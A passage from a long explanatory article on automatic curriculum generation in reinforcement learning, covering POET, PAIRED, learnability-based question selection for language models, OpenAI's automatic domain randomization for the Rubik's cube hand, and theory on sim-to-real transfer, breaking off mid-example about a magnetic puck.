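# Can automatic curriculum generation move from simulators to open-ended real-world science?

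## What does automatic curriculum generation need in order to work?

Automatic curriculum generation refers to machine-learning methods in which a program produces the problems that an AI system trains on and adjusts them to what the system can currently do. People used to do this by hand, ordering exercises from easy to hard or collecting questions of roughly the right difficulty. A curriculum generator uses the learner's own results instead. The methods were developed in games and simulated robotics and are now also used to train language models. In science, an experiment may take months and nobody knows the right answers in advance, so whether the methods can extend there depends on what they need in order to work.

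Most automatic curriculum methods use reinforcement learning. Over a very large number of trials, a program tries some behaviour, receives a number called the reward, and shifts the parameters of its neural network toward whatever earned more reward than average. When the learner is a language model, the behaviour is a written answer, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end, when a checker marks the answer right or wrong. If every attempt at a question fails, or every attempt succeeds, no attempt beats the average and the network learns nothing from that question. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows this for several standard training algorithms. Computing time spent on such questions is wasted, and as the learner improves, it answers more of its old questions correctly every time and can no longer learn from them.

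### Generate, try, score, adjust

Curriculum generators work in a loop. The generator produces a problem, the learner tries it, an automatic procedure scores the attempts, and the generator uses the scores to adjust the next problems. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, which trained a robot hand in increasingly varied simulations, uses this loop, and so do recent generators of research tasks for language models.

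*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolves two-dimensional obstacle courses together with the two-legged walkers that cross them. A few numbers set each course's stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. It then repeatedly creates new courses by slightly changing the numbers of courses whose walkers already do well, and trains each walker on its own course. From time to time, it also tests the walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better. A new course enters the population only if its first walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. A course counts as solved when a walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

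Direct training failed on some of the resulting courses. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on each of three courses, and the best scores from five runs were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacle because falling carried a 100-point penalty. A conventional curriculum that moved step by step toward the target course often solved the easiest class of POET's courses but fell well short on the harder ones. These comparisons favour POET, since it had already solved the test courses. When the team switched off the exchange of walkers between courses, POET solved none of the hardest class. One episode suggests why the exchange helps. A walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling on its knees. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when POET copied that descendant back to flat ground, it soon walked better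 than the original had. The stumps were useful practice, but no planner aiming for a good flat-ground gait would have chosen them.

POET's band of acceptable scores is a number somebody picked by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced it with a comparison between two learners. Their system, PAIRED, has a generator that lays out a maze, a "protagonist" that the whole exercise is meant to train, and an "antagonist" that attempts the same maze. The generator's reward is the regret:

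Regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

Here θ is the layout of the maze and U is the total reward a learner collects in it. A generator rewarded only for the protagonist's failures would wall off the goal. Regret removes that incentive, because both learners fail in an impossible maze and the regret is zero. Learners get more reward for solving a maze faster, so regret tends to be highest in the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze as well as the antagonist does, the generator has to produce a harder one.

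Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on human-designed mazes that they had not seen in training. PAIRED's learners did clearly better than the others but still failed most trials, reaching the goal 40% of the time in one difficult maze and 18% in another. Learners trained on mazes generated only to make them fail reached it 10% and 0% of the time, and learners trained on random layouts never reached it in either maze.

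Calculating true regret requires knowing the best possible score in an environment, which is seldom known, so later systems approximated it. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that these approximations tracked the learner's success rate rather than regret, so much of the training went into environments the learner had already mastered. The paper instead directly measured what earlier systems had been looking for, which was whether the learner solves an environment sometimes but not always. The measure is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It is zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds, and highest when the learner succeeds half the time.

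Foster and colleagues applied this measure to language models. Their method has the model attempt each question in a pool eight times, computes p(1 − p) for each question, and usually trains on the quarter with the highest values. Across five combinations of algorithm and mathematics dataset, the models reached the ordinary method's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer training steps and finished 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. The models were small, and the step counts exclude the extra attempts needed to pick the questions.

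Foster's questions came from existing collections, but in the self-play systems of 2025 and 2026 the model also writes the problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: a proposer creates problems, a solver attempts them, a verifier checks the answers, and the proposer gets a higher reward for tasks near the edge of the solver's ability. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the solver gets eight attempts at each problem, and training drops any problem it solves zero times or eight times. POET filtered problems in much the same way seven years earlier, using a far less powerful system.

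### The five conditions

Each step of the loop takes something for granted, and in a simulator it is easy to forget how much.

Automatic curriculum generation first needs **a space of problems that a program can write down**. POET's problems vary only in their stumps, gaps, steps and roughness, so they can never include a door or a game of chess. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) loosened this restriction by having a language model write each new environment as computer code, which in principle covers any task that a computer can simulate, though in practice it used only one physics simulator. A program can also write down a great many scientific questions, since a language model can produce thousands of hypotheses, but it cannot write down the part of the world that determines the answers.

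Automatic curriculum generation also needs **fast trials**. A full POET run went through up to 25,200 rounds, with 20 active courses and 512 sampled walkers per course per round. That makes as many as 258 million simulated walks, in about ten days on 256 processor cores. At one experiment a day, the same number would take about 700,000 years. Later methods need far fewer trials, but the gap is too large for ordinary efficiency gains to close. *SCI-PRM* (2026) points out that even in computing, protein-folding simulations and analyses of complex chemical reactions are too slow to run at every step of large-scale training.

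The loop also relies on **the ability to reset and repeat**. POET stores the random seed of every course so it can rebuild the course exactly. PAIRED runs both learners several times in the same maze because a single run gives too noisy an estimate of regret. Each environment OMNI-EPIC generates has a reset function that puts the learner and the objects back where they started. Without the ability to repeat a run from the same starting conditions, a difference between two results might come from the learner or from the environment, and the generator could not distinguish the two.

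Automatic curriculum generation also needs **an automatic score**. POET gives points for forward movement, makes small deductions for tilting and effort, and takes off 100 for falling. In mathematics and programming, the score comes from a verifier, such as a proof checker or a program test. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of artificial worlds for training discovery agents, sets stricter requirements for scoring scientific skill. The check must be exact and use something the agent cannot look up, and no strategy that skips the reasoning may score well. R-Zero, a system reviewed in *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026), uses a looser score. Its answer key is the solver's own majority vote, which becomes less reliable as the questions get harder, and a curriculum is supposed to make them harder. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey,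 cites evidence that self-play collapses by default when nothing anchors the reward to reality or when the filter on training data fails.

The last condition is **a learnability signal estimated from many attempts**, and it depends on three of the others. Estimating p, the learner's success rate, requires trials that are practical to repeat, a problem that stays the same between attempts, and a score for each attempt. Foster and colleagues' standard settings use eight attempts at each of four candidate questions for every one that the method keeps, or 32 attempts per chosen question. Even eight attempts give only a rough estimate. If the learner solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three, and the generator will discard the problem as impossible. For a language model doing arithmetic, 32 attempts take very little compute. A laboratory would use up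 its budget if it ran 32 experiments just to find out whether one problem was worth practising on.

Zitnik (2026) draws a similar contrast in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate costs almost nothing and is often instant, and methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved on bounds that had stood for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. The table shows how three common kinds of empirical work typically compare on the five conditions, though individual fields vary a good deal.

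| The loop needs | Wet laboratory | Clinical trial | Field study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems a program can write down | Partly: recipes and protocols, within the limits of instruments and materials | Barely: every protocol needs ethical and regulatory approval | Barely: site and season fix most of the conditions |
| Cheap trials | Hours to weeks each, plus materials and instrument time | Often years, at great expense | Often one per season |
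| Reset and repeat | Fresh samples, with variation between batches | No: treatment changes the patient, and the next patient differs | No: the same weather and populations do not recur |
| Automatic score | Readings yes, their meaning often no | An outcome fixed in advance, visible only across many patients | Measurements with many possible causes |
| Learnability signal from many attempts | A handful of repeats | Rarely more than one or two attempts | Usually one attempt |

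The laboratory column is the least discouraging because laboratories are built to repeat experiments. In the columns further to the right, lack of money is less and less of the problem. For example, a richer sponsor can enrol more patients but cannot repeat the same illness in one patient.

### Why anyone wants to extend the loop

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes "AI-generating algorithms" as a route to general artificial intelligence. Researchers would automate the search for network architectures, learning algorithms, and environments to learn in, rather than invent the components of intelligence one by one and then fit them together. Clune, a co-author of POET, judged generating the environments to be the hardest and least studied of the three. The main argument for the plan is that a similar process, Darwinian evolution, kept producing new niches and organisms to fill them and eventually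 produced the human mind, though it required more computation than anyone could run today.

Clune calls the proposal a bet on learning in simulated worlds. The generating loop may be slow and enormously wasteful, provided that it produces a learner that needs very few examples, as people do. The methods might reach science either by running the loop on real experiments or by running it in simulation and using only the finished learner in the real world. The table above counts heavily against the first approach. Its objections don't apply to the second, but that approach needs skills learned in simulation to carry over to the real world. Clune also left open what the generator's own reward should be and how to keep its environments relevant to problems that people care about.

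*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that superhuman AI requires this kind of process. It calls a system open-ended to a given observer if what the system produces is both novel and learnable. The products are novel if, however much the observer has learned, some later ones will be harder to predict. They are learnable if studying more of the past products makes later ones easier to predict. A television showing static stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of static. A television that jumps between arbitrary channels isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

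Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman system must be able to make discoveries that are new to people, since by definition it would outdo every human at a wide range of tasks. In their view, a model trained on a fixed body of data cannot supply novelty forever, because an observer who has modelled the data will eventually find nothing new in it. They also think nobody is likely to collect in advance a dataset that teaches discovery, because what counts as new depends on what has already appeared. They conclude that the system must gather evidence as it goes, and they take the scientific method as their model for how to do this.

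The first step is close to true by definition. The argument depends mainly on the third, a judgement about efficiency that one can reasonably doubt, since a learner trained on enough records of past discovery might pick up the general skill. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows that a superhuman system would have to keep generating new problems, but leaves open whether any existing generator can. The paper's own examples give reason for doubt. It predicts that POET will stop producing new problems once its walkers can cross every terrain its parameters allow. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, began to plateau after about a month.

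Investors are already funding this work, before the theory is settled. Recursive Superintelligence, which Clune co-founded, came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million. According to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), the company regards open-ended algorithms as part of the fastest path to superintelligence and will start with research on AI itself, where the experiments run on computers. Kenneth Stanley, another co-author of POET, leads a team at Lila Sciences that is taking the harder approach of working with automated physical laboratories. In the company's *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), team member David D'Ambrosio concedes that algorithms that work in toy domains turn out to rely on assumptions that fail in the real world.

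### Problems for practice and problems for their answers

Open-ended science here means research in which the questions change as results come in. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between systems that pursue a question set by people and systems that choose what to ask. Automating tests of a thousand compounds for one property does not make the research open-ended. It becomes open-ended when an odd result leads somebody to ask about a different property. Thomas Sheppard, a colleague of Stanley's at Lila, remembers an internship at a maker of synthetic diamonds where the procedure was to throw out batches that scored badly. Sheppard kept analysing some of the rejects and found that the fixed score measured the wrong thing, because the rejects were the samples the company needed.

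"Generating problems" can mean generating training problems, which are meant to improve the learner, or research problems, which are worth solving for their answers. Nobody needs a simulated walker to cross a particular ditch, so the solution can be discarded once the walker has learned from it. Solving a research problem may also improve the researcher, but that is a side benefit.

The difference undermines the most successful method, which selects problems by their success rate, p. A success rate of one half marks an ideal training problem, but the figure hardly makes sense for a research problem, which needs only one trustworthy success. Nor does p(1 − p) measure whether an answer is worth having. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins may produce obscure theorems and useless proteins, all of them new and suitably difficult. *Scaling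 Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026), which trains agents to analyse scientific data, acknowledges that a step accepted by the training environment is valid for the assigned task but is not necessarily a novel discovery.

The same problem can serve both training and discovery. A system that trains by proving its own conjectures may prove one that mathematicians want, and the proof checker works the same way in either case. In *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, the researcher who writes as shash42 proposes making this overlap deliberate by training models on research itself, because research requires long-term planning, efficient use of evidence and tolerance of uncertainty, which current models lack. The essay's strongest point is that a result that took years to reach can be quick to check. But shash42 concedes that most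 science needs wet labs or human studies and that outcomes arrive late, and admits having little idea what the training loop would look like.

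## What did OpenAI's Rubik's cube experiment show?

In October 2019, OpenAI released a video of a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. The neural network that moved the fingers had trained only in simulation, on a curriculum that adjusted automatically to the network's progress. The experiment therefore tested generating a curriculum in a simulator and using only the trained network in the real world.

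OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports that the project began in May 2017 and had a simulated hand solving the cube by July. A year later the real hand could still only turn a plain block, and solving the real cube took another fifteen months. The obstacle was the reality gap, the difference between how a simulator and the real system behave. Friction and elasticity are very hard to measure in a robot hand or in a puzzle made of 26 interlocking pieces, and a network trained in one slightly inaccurate simulator learns behaviour that fits that simulator's errors.

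### Domain randomization

Domain randomization means training across many randomly varied versions of a simulator, in the hope that the real world will behave like one more variation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the visual form of the method to 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres without training on any real images. Other groups soon also randomized masses, friction and delays.

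The robot hand relied on a separate vision network to estimate the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. To measure the effect of randomization, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained one version of this network with randomized images and one without. The version trained without randomization did better in simulation, with an average orientation error of 4.0° compared with 6.5°. On real images, its error rose to 129°, about what random guessing would give, while the other version's error rose only to 7.8°.

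Somebody has to decide how far each property should vary. If the ranges are too narrow, the real robot may fall outside them, and if they are too wide, the network may not learn the task. For the 2018 block task, OpenAI's engineers spent months adjusting the ranges by hand and testing the results on the robot. They developed automatic domain randomization (ADR) to replace that work.

### How ADR widens a range

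ADR describes each simulated world by numbers λ₁ to λ_d, which set properties such as cube size, finger friction and motor delay. For each number, it keeps a lower limit φᴸ and an upper limit φᴴ and draws values uniformly between them. At first the two limits are equal, at a value calibrated to the real robot, so training starts in a single simulated world.

In about half of the training episodes, ADR draws every parameter from its current range. In the other half, it uses "boundary sampling", which sets one randomly chosen parameter to its lower or upper limit and draws the rest as usual. ADR then counts how many goals the network reaches before it drops the object, runs out of time or completes 50. This count measures how well the network performs at that limit.

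Each limit has its own performance buffer, a list of these counts. Once a buffer holds 240 of them, ADR takes the average and empties the buffer. If the average is 20 or more, the limit moves outward by 0.02, and if it is 10 or less, the limit moves inward by the same amount. Otherwise the limit stays where it is.

For example, the simulator calculates the length of the cube's edge as 5.7 cm × e^(0.15λ), where λ is the parameter for cube size, so λ = 0 gives the default size. The averages in this table are invented for illustration, but the thresholds and step size are real.

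| Update | Limit tested | Average goals reached (invented) | Effect | Range of λ afterwards | Cube sizes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0 to 0 | 5.700 cm only |
| 1 | Upper, at 0 | 23.1 | Moves outward | 0 to 0.02 | 5.700–5.717 cm |
| 2 | Lower, at 0 | 21.4 | Moves outward | −0.02 to 0.02 | 5.683–5.717 cm |
| 3 | Upper, at 0.02 | 16.0 | Stays | −0.02 to 0.02 | 5.683–5.717 cm |
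| 4 | Upper, at 0.02 | 20.6 | Moves outward | −0.02 to 0.04 | 5.683–5.734 cm |
| 5 | Upper, at 0.04 | 9.2 | Moves back | −0.02 to 0.02 | 5.683–5.717 cm |

The drop in the last row probably occurs because dozens of other ranges have widened in the meantime, so the network now has to handle the larger cube together with stranger friction and longer delays. A fraction of a millimetre in cube size would not cause the drop on its own. The size limit can rise again once the network performs well under these conditions.

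By the end of OpenAI's training, the simulated cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, corresponding to λ from about −1 to 1. Reaching that range in steps of 0.02 takes about 100 outward moves, and so at least 24,000 test episodes for cube size alone, which is practical only in a simulator.

To express how varied the training has become, Akkaya and colleagues use the entropy of the distribution, which here is the average logarithm of the widths:

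H = (1/d) Σᵢ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

The unit of entropy is nats per dimension, and higher entropy means wider ranges. A range of width 0.04, as at the end of the table, contributes about −3.2, a width of 1 contributes 0, and a width of 2 contributes about 0.7.

ADR's thresholds serve the same purpose as POET's band of acceptable scores, but ADR trains a single network to handle all the worlds it generates, rather than a separate walker for each course.

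ADR can vary only what the simulator models. To imitate effects that the simulator left out, the team added a second network that pushed on the cube and altered the hand's movements. In simulated tests, a network with random weights, redrawn each episode, worked better than one trained to cause trouble, which the team had expected to work best. Akkaya and colleagues think that the variety of the disturbances matters more than their strength.

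### The block: similar in simulation, far apart on the robot

The team compared ADR with manual randomization on the simpler task of turning a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. They tested each policy (a trained network that controls the hand) in 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones. The small, medium and large ADR policies are snapshots from a single training run.

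| Policy | Training time | Entropy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the robot (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual randomization | 13.78 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| ADR (Small) | 0.64 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| ADR (Medium) | 4.37 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| ADR (Large) | 13.76 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| ADR (XL) | Longer, with more computers | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 |
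| ADR (XXL) | Longer, with more computers | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

The manual policy and ADR (Large) had the same training time, computing power and network design. The manual policy scored slightly higher in simulation, but this ranking reversed on the robot. There, ADR (Large) achieved about five times as many successes, and six of its ten trials equalled or beat the manual policy's best trial.

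The simulated test helps explain this. It used manually set ranges, which were familiar to the manual policy but which no ADR policy had trained on. A high score showed that a policy could handle those simulated conditions, but the real robot evidently behaved differently. The simulated scores ranked the ADR policies correctly but gave little idea of how much their performance would differ on the real robot. From ADR (Large) to ADR (XXL), the simulated score rose by 15%, while the real score more than doubled.

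ADR's advantage over manual ranges is less clear than it looks in the table. The manual ranges dated from 2018, when a policy trained with them averaged 18.8 successes on the robot. The team then modified both the hand and the simulator, and when they reran the same policy in 2019, it averaged only 4.0. This could count in ADR's favour, since the hand-tuned ranges stopped working when the hardware changed. But it also means that ADR beat manual ranges that nobody had retuned for the new hardware. ADR (Large) and ADR (XL) fell short of the 2018 result. Only ADR (XXL) clearly passed it, and it had received more training than the manual policy in the comparison.

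Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the gradual widening mattered, or only the ranges it ended with. They took the ranges ADR had reached at four points in its training and trained new policies from scratch on each set, keeping the ranges fixed. A normal ADR run improved faster than all of them, and policies with wider fixed ranges took longer to learn. The researchers suspect that on a hard enough task, a policy that starts with wide ranges would never succeed often enough to learn, which is roughly what happened to the walkers trained directly on POET's hardest courses. They measured learning speed only in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradual widening also improves transfer to the robot.

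### The cube

The team tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it by following a fixed sequence of 43 goals: 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips that bring a different face to the top. Scrambling the cube is as hard for the fingers as solving it, and it saved people from having to set up each trial. Reaching 22 goals counted as half a scramble.

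| Policy | How the system sensed the turning of the faces | Mean goals reached (± standard error) | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual randomization | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR (XL) | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR (XXL) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 60% | 20% |
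| ADR (XXL) | Cameras | 12.8 ± 3.4 | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI announced success rates of 60% and 20% without mentioning that they came from a cube with electronic sensors inside, which reported the angle of each face by Bluetooth. When the system estimated the angles from camera images instead, the rates fell to 20% and 0%. Even then, the cube had a notch cut out of each centre sticker, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

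The 20% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten trials, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. One of the best policy's trials ended after 42 goals, one short of a full scramble, and another ended after 21, one short of half. But the full scramble was close to the hardest possible test, since almost every position can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter-turns.

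After two weeks of training each, ADR did only slightly better than manual randomization, and neither policy got halfway through a solve. The successes came after several months of continuous training on 64 graphics processors and 29,440 processor cores. During those months the team also kept improving the simulator, ADR itself and the network. The cube training totaled roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. ADR (XL) and ADR (XXL) had almost the same entropy, at 0.467 and 0.479, but ADR (XL) averaged 17.8 goals and ADR (XXL) averaged 26.8. Most of that difference must come from chance or from something other than wider ranges.

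### Learning about the surroundings while running

The policy's parameters no longer changed once it was on the robot, but it had a memory, a set of numbers that it carried forward and updated at each step. ADR was based on the idea that if the training worlds varied enough, no single way of moving the fingers would suit them all, and the network would be too small to memorize a solution for each. The network would then have to learn how to find out what kind of world it was in.

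To look for signs of this, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. The first flip took the longest, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster. Failures were also most common early on. The researchers timed only the trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise trials in difficult simulated worlds would have dropped out and the average would have improved without any learning.

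OpenAI's researchers then disturbed the policy after the 10th and 30th flips. They erased its memory in one version, changed the physics of the simulation in another, and disabled a random joint of the hand in a third. After each disturbance, performance got worse and then gradually recovered. When a joint was disabled from the start, the policy kept improving over all 50 flips but never fully caught up with its performance with an intact hand.

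The team also trained a small separate network to read the policy's memory and predict, for example, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial, its predictions were close to chance. Within seconds, they were right more than 80% of the time for cube size, though only 50–60% for mass. In tests on the block, size predictions were also more accurate for policies trained on wider ranges, rising from 68% for ADR (Small) to 83% for ADR (XL).

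A readout of this kind shows that the memory contains the information, but not that the policy uses it. Erasing the memory doesn't settle this either, because the policy received positions but no speeds, so the erasure probably also removed information about how the cube was moving at that moment. The test with the disabled joint is better evidence, because improvement that continues over 50 flips, or more than three minutes, can hardly come from keeping track of recent motion.

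These measurements all come from simulation. In separate tests on the real robot, the team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several flips and turns in each test, but nobody measured how much worse it did or whether it improved with practice.

Akkaya and colleagues call this behaviour "emergent meta-learning", which they define narrowly as learning how the current environment responds to actions. Engineers call this online system identification. By the end of training, gravity in the simulator ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, so the policy had practised with many strengths of gravity but always with the same law. Preparing a system for unknown laws is harder.

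### What people supplied

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) removed the need to choose the width of each randomization range, but people with a great deal of domain knowledge built nearly everything else. OpenAI's claim that ADR "removes the need for domain knowledge" is therefore too broad.

OpenAI first had to build a usable simulator. Its model of the cube had 26 solid pieces and 66 ways to move, and it jammed until the team shaved 1.425 millimetres off the edges of each piece. They calibrated the cube only roughly and relied on ADR to compensate for the errors. They modelled the hand much more carefully, adding tendons and pulleys so that the finger joints bent in the right order, and adjusting the model until its movements matched recordings from the real hand. On a simplified cube with only two turning faces, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 turns on the robot,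 and one trained in the improved simulator averaged 14.3. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten trials and the results varied widely, but it looks about as large as many of the gains from ADR.

People also wrote the list of parameters that ADR could vary, and ADR could not add to it. They set the reward, which increased with progress toward the current goal, with 5 points added for reaching it and 20 subtracted for dropping the cube. A fixed rule generated the practice goals, regardless of how well the policy was doing. If the cube's faces were aligned, the goal was a turn of the top face half of the time and a flip otherwise. On the robot, an existing program called Kociemba's solver computed the moves to solve the cube, and the policy only carried them out.

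ADR therefore varied the conditions of one fixed task. However long it ran, it could not have produced a different puzzle or a reason to be interested in one. The closest laboratory equivalent would be practising a single procedure with equipment that behaves a little differently each day, which would teach a robot technician a useful skill.

ADR also generated the curriculum without the real robot, adjusting its ranges using only scores from simulation. OpenAI used measurements from the robot to calibrate the simulator before training, and trials on the robot to test the results.

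### What later robotics kept

Robotics researchers still use ADR, often in a simpler form. In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms with many-fingered hands to pick up pegs and insert them into holes. Their version has 50 preset levels of difficulty, and training moves up a level whenever the success rate exceeds 40%. As the levels rise, gravity increases from zero to its normal strength, for example, and the reward also requires more precise placement. *LUCID* (2026) similarly runs many simulations in parallel, each moving up a level after a success and down after a failure, and the average level determines how much the conditions vary.

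In both of these systems, people again choose the final ranges, which ADR was supposed to do automatically. Both keep ADR's pacing, which OpenAI's own experiment with fixed ranges had supported. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) stays closer to ADR, widening the ranges as a simulated hand gets better at turning a cube. It reports progress in nats per dimension.

Training now takes much less simulated experience. Lee and colleagues first trained robot hands to grasp and reposition simple shapes. This general training took 57 simulated years for one robot and 228 for the other, or 25 and 100 hours of real time. The tasks are too different from the cube for a strict comparison with its 13,000 years. On the real robots, policies that relied on cameras inserted the harder of two pegs in 3 of 10 attempts. Adding touch sensors to the fingertips of one robot raised this to 8 of 10.

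The camera-based policies learned from policies that succeeded 85–89% of the time in simulation, but those received information straight from the simulator that no camera provides. For the robot without touch sensors, the camera-based policy succeeded in simulation 47% of the time on the harder peg and 65% on the easier one, much closer to its real results of 3 and 5 out of 10. So most of the drop in success occurred in simulation, when the policy had to rely on cameras. Lee and colleagues name perception as the main remaining bottleneck.

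*Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a related method to a scientific instrument. It trains a laser-pulse controller in simulation using DORAEMON, a technique that varies the conditions as much as possible while keeping the success rate above 50%. As in the cube experiment, the task stays the same while the conditions vary.

Other researchers have dropped the adaptive ranges. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses broad ranges chosen by hand with little tuning, and also varies the starting state of each attempt. In DrEureka, a system He and Xu discuss, a language model writes the ranges and the reward, and the results match those of human designers.

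Another alternative is to make the simulator more accurate using data from the real robot. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) does this for a robot's motors. It favors this over randomization because the real system may lie outside the randomized ranges, and ranges that are too broad can make a policy overcautious. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) likewise estimates the physical properties of legged robots from their recorded movements.

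He and Xu conclude that researchers still choose the ranges largely by trial and error. Soft materials show the limits of randomization most clearly, because simulators model them badly and camera images don't show how stretchy or stiff they are. In one experiment He and Xu describe, a robot trained with randomized visuals and physics succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task, but only about 40% when it had to fold the cloth diagonally. They find that for such materials, adding more randomization narrows the reality gap less than anything else researchers have tried.

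## Can practice in simulated worlds prepare a system for unknown laws?

Automatic domain randomization prepared OpenAI's robot hand for uncertain values of friction, size and delay, which engineers had already included in the simulator. In science, the unknown is often a mechanism that nobody has thought to include. Whether simulated practice prepares a system for such a mechanism depends on what the system learns from it.

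### Inside the family of simulated worlds

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, calculated how much reward a learner can lose by training only in simulation. They treat the simulator as a family of worlds, U, with the same states, actions and rewards, but an action can have different results in each world. Setting the friction to a particular value, for example, picks out one world. They assume that the real world, M*, belongs to the family, although the learner doesn't know which member it is.

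They define the loss from training in simulation as

Gap(π) = V*(M*) − V^π(M*)

Here V*(M*) is the reward the best policy for the real world would collect over a trial of H steps, and V^π(M*) is the reward the trained policy π collects there. The largest possible gap between the two is H.

In its ideal form, domain randomization finds the policy with the highest average reward across the family. For a family of M worlds, Chen and colleagues prove that this policy's gap is at most a constant times

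D √(M³ H log(MH))

D measures how hard it is to move between states. In every world, some policy gets from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on the total loss grows with the square root of H. If a trial is 100 times as long, this bound is about ten times as large, so the bound on the loss per step is about a tenth as large.

The core of the proof begins with the assumption that some policy comes within C of the best possible reward in each of the M worlds. Its average shortfall is then at most C. The domain-randomized policy has the highest average reward, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its shortfalls in all M worlds add up to at most MC. Since no shortfall can be negative, the shortfall in any single world, including the real one, is at most MC.

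When the worlds differ clearly from one another, Chen and colleagues construct a policy with a small C. It tries actions whose results distinguish the worlds, eliminates the worlds that don't fit, and then acts optimally in the one that remains. This policy needs a memory because it has to act on what its earlier actions revealed. A policy without memory behaves the same way in a given state whichever world it is in, and in the worst case its loss per step never shrinks. OpenAI's cube policy fits this account, since its memory held information about the cube's size within seconds.

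However, the guarantee is loose. With 100 worlds and D = 10, and ignoring the constant, the bound falls below the worst possible gap only for trials longer than about 2.6 billion steps. Real policies can do much better than this worst-case bound, so the theorem explains why domain randomization can work but does not predict how well it will.

The theorem also requires that no mistake be permanent. If the learner can enter a state it cannot leave, D has no limit and the gap can grow in proportion to H. Many experiments cannot be undone, for example when a test uses up the only sample.

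Properties such as friction vary continuously, so simulators used in practice contain infinitely many worlds. For this case, Chen and colleagues divide the main part of the bound by the share of simulated worlds that closely resemble the real one. If that share falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, this part of the bound becomes 100 times larger. Adding more kinds of worlds makes the simulator more likely to include some that resemble reality, but it can also make such worlds rarer in training.

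### When the real world is outside the family

The proof works because the real world's shortfall is one of the M shortfalls in the sum. If the real world is outside the family, its shortfall is not in the sum, so the bound does not limit it. Chen and colleagues do not analyse this case. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, also assumes that the real world is one of the simulated ones.

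Strictly speaking, OpenAI's real robot hand was outside the family of simulated hands too, since none matched it exactly. The policy worked because some simulated hands were similar enough for the task. That is enough for controlling a robot, but the difference between reality and the most similar simulated world may be what a scientist needs to discover.

Suppose a learner has trained in a simulator of a puck sliding across a table. The simulator covers every value of friction but has no magnetism. The real puck is a magnet floating on a cushion of air above a copper plate, so it has almost no friction. But its movement induces electric currents in the copper, and these slow the puck more strongly the faster it moves.

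In the simulator, a puck launched at speed v stops after a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the strength of gravity. The real puck stops after a distance of v/k, where k measures the magnetic drag. With k set to 2 per second, the learner would see these results:

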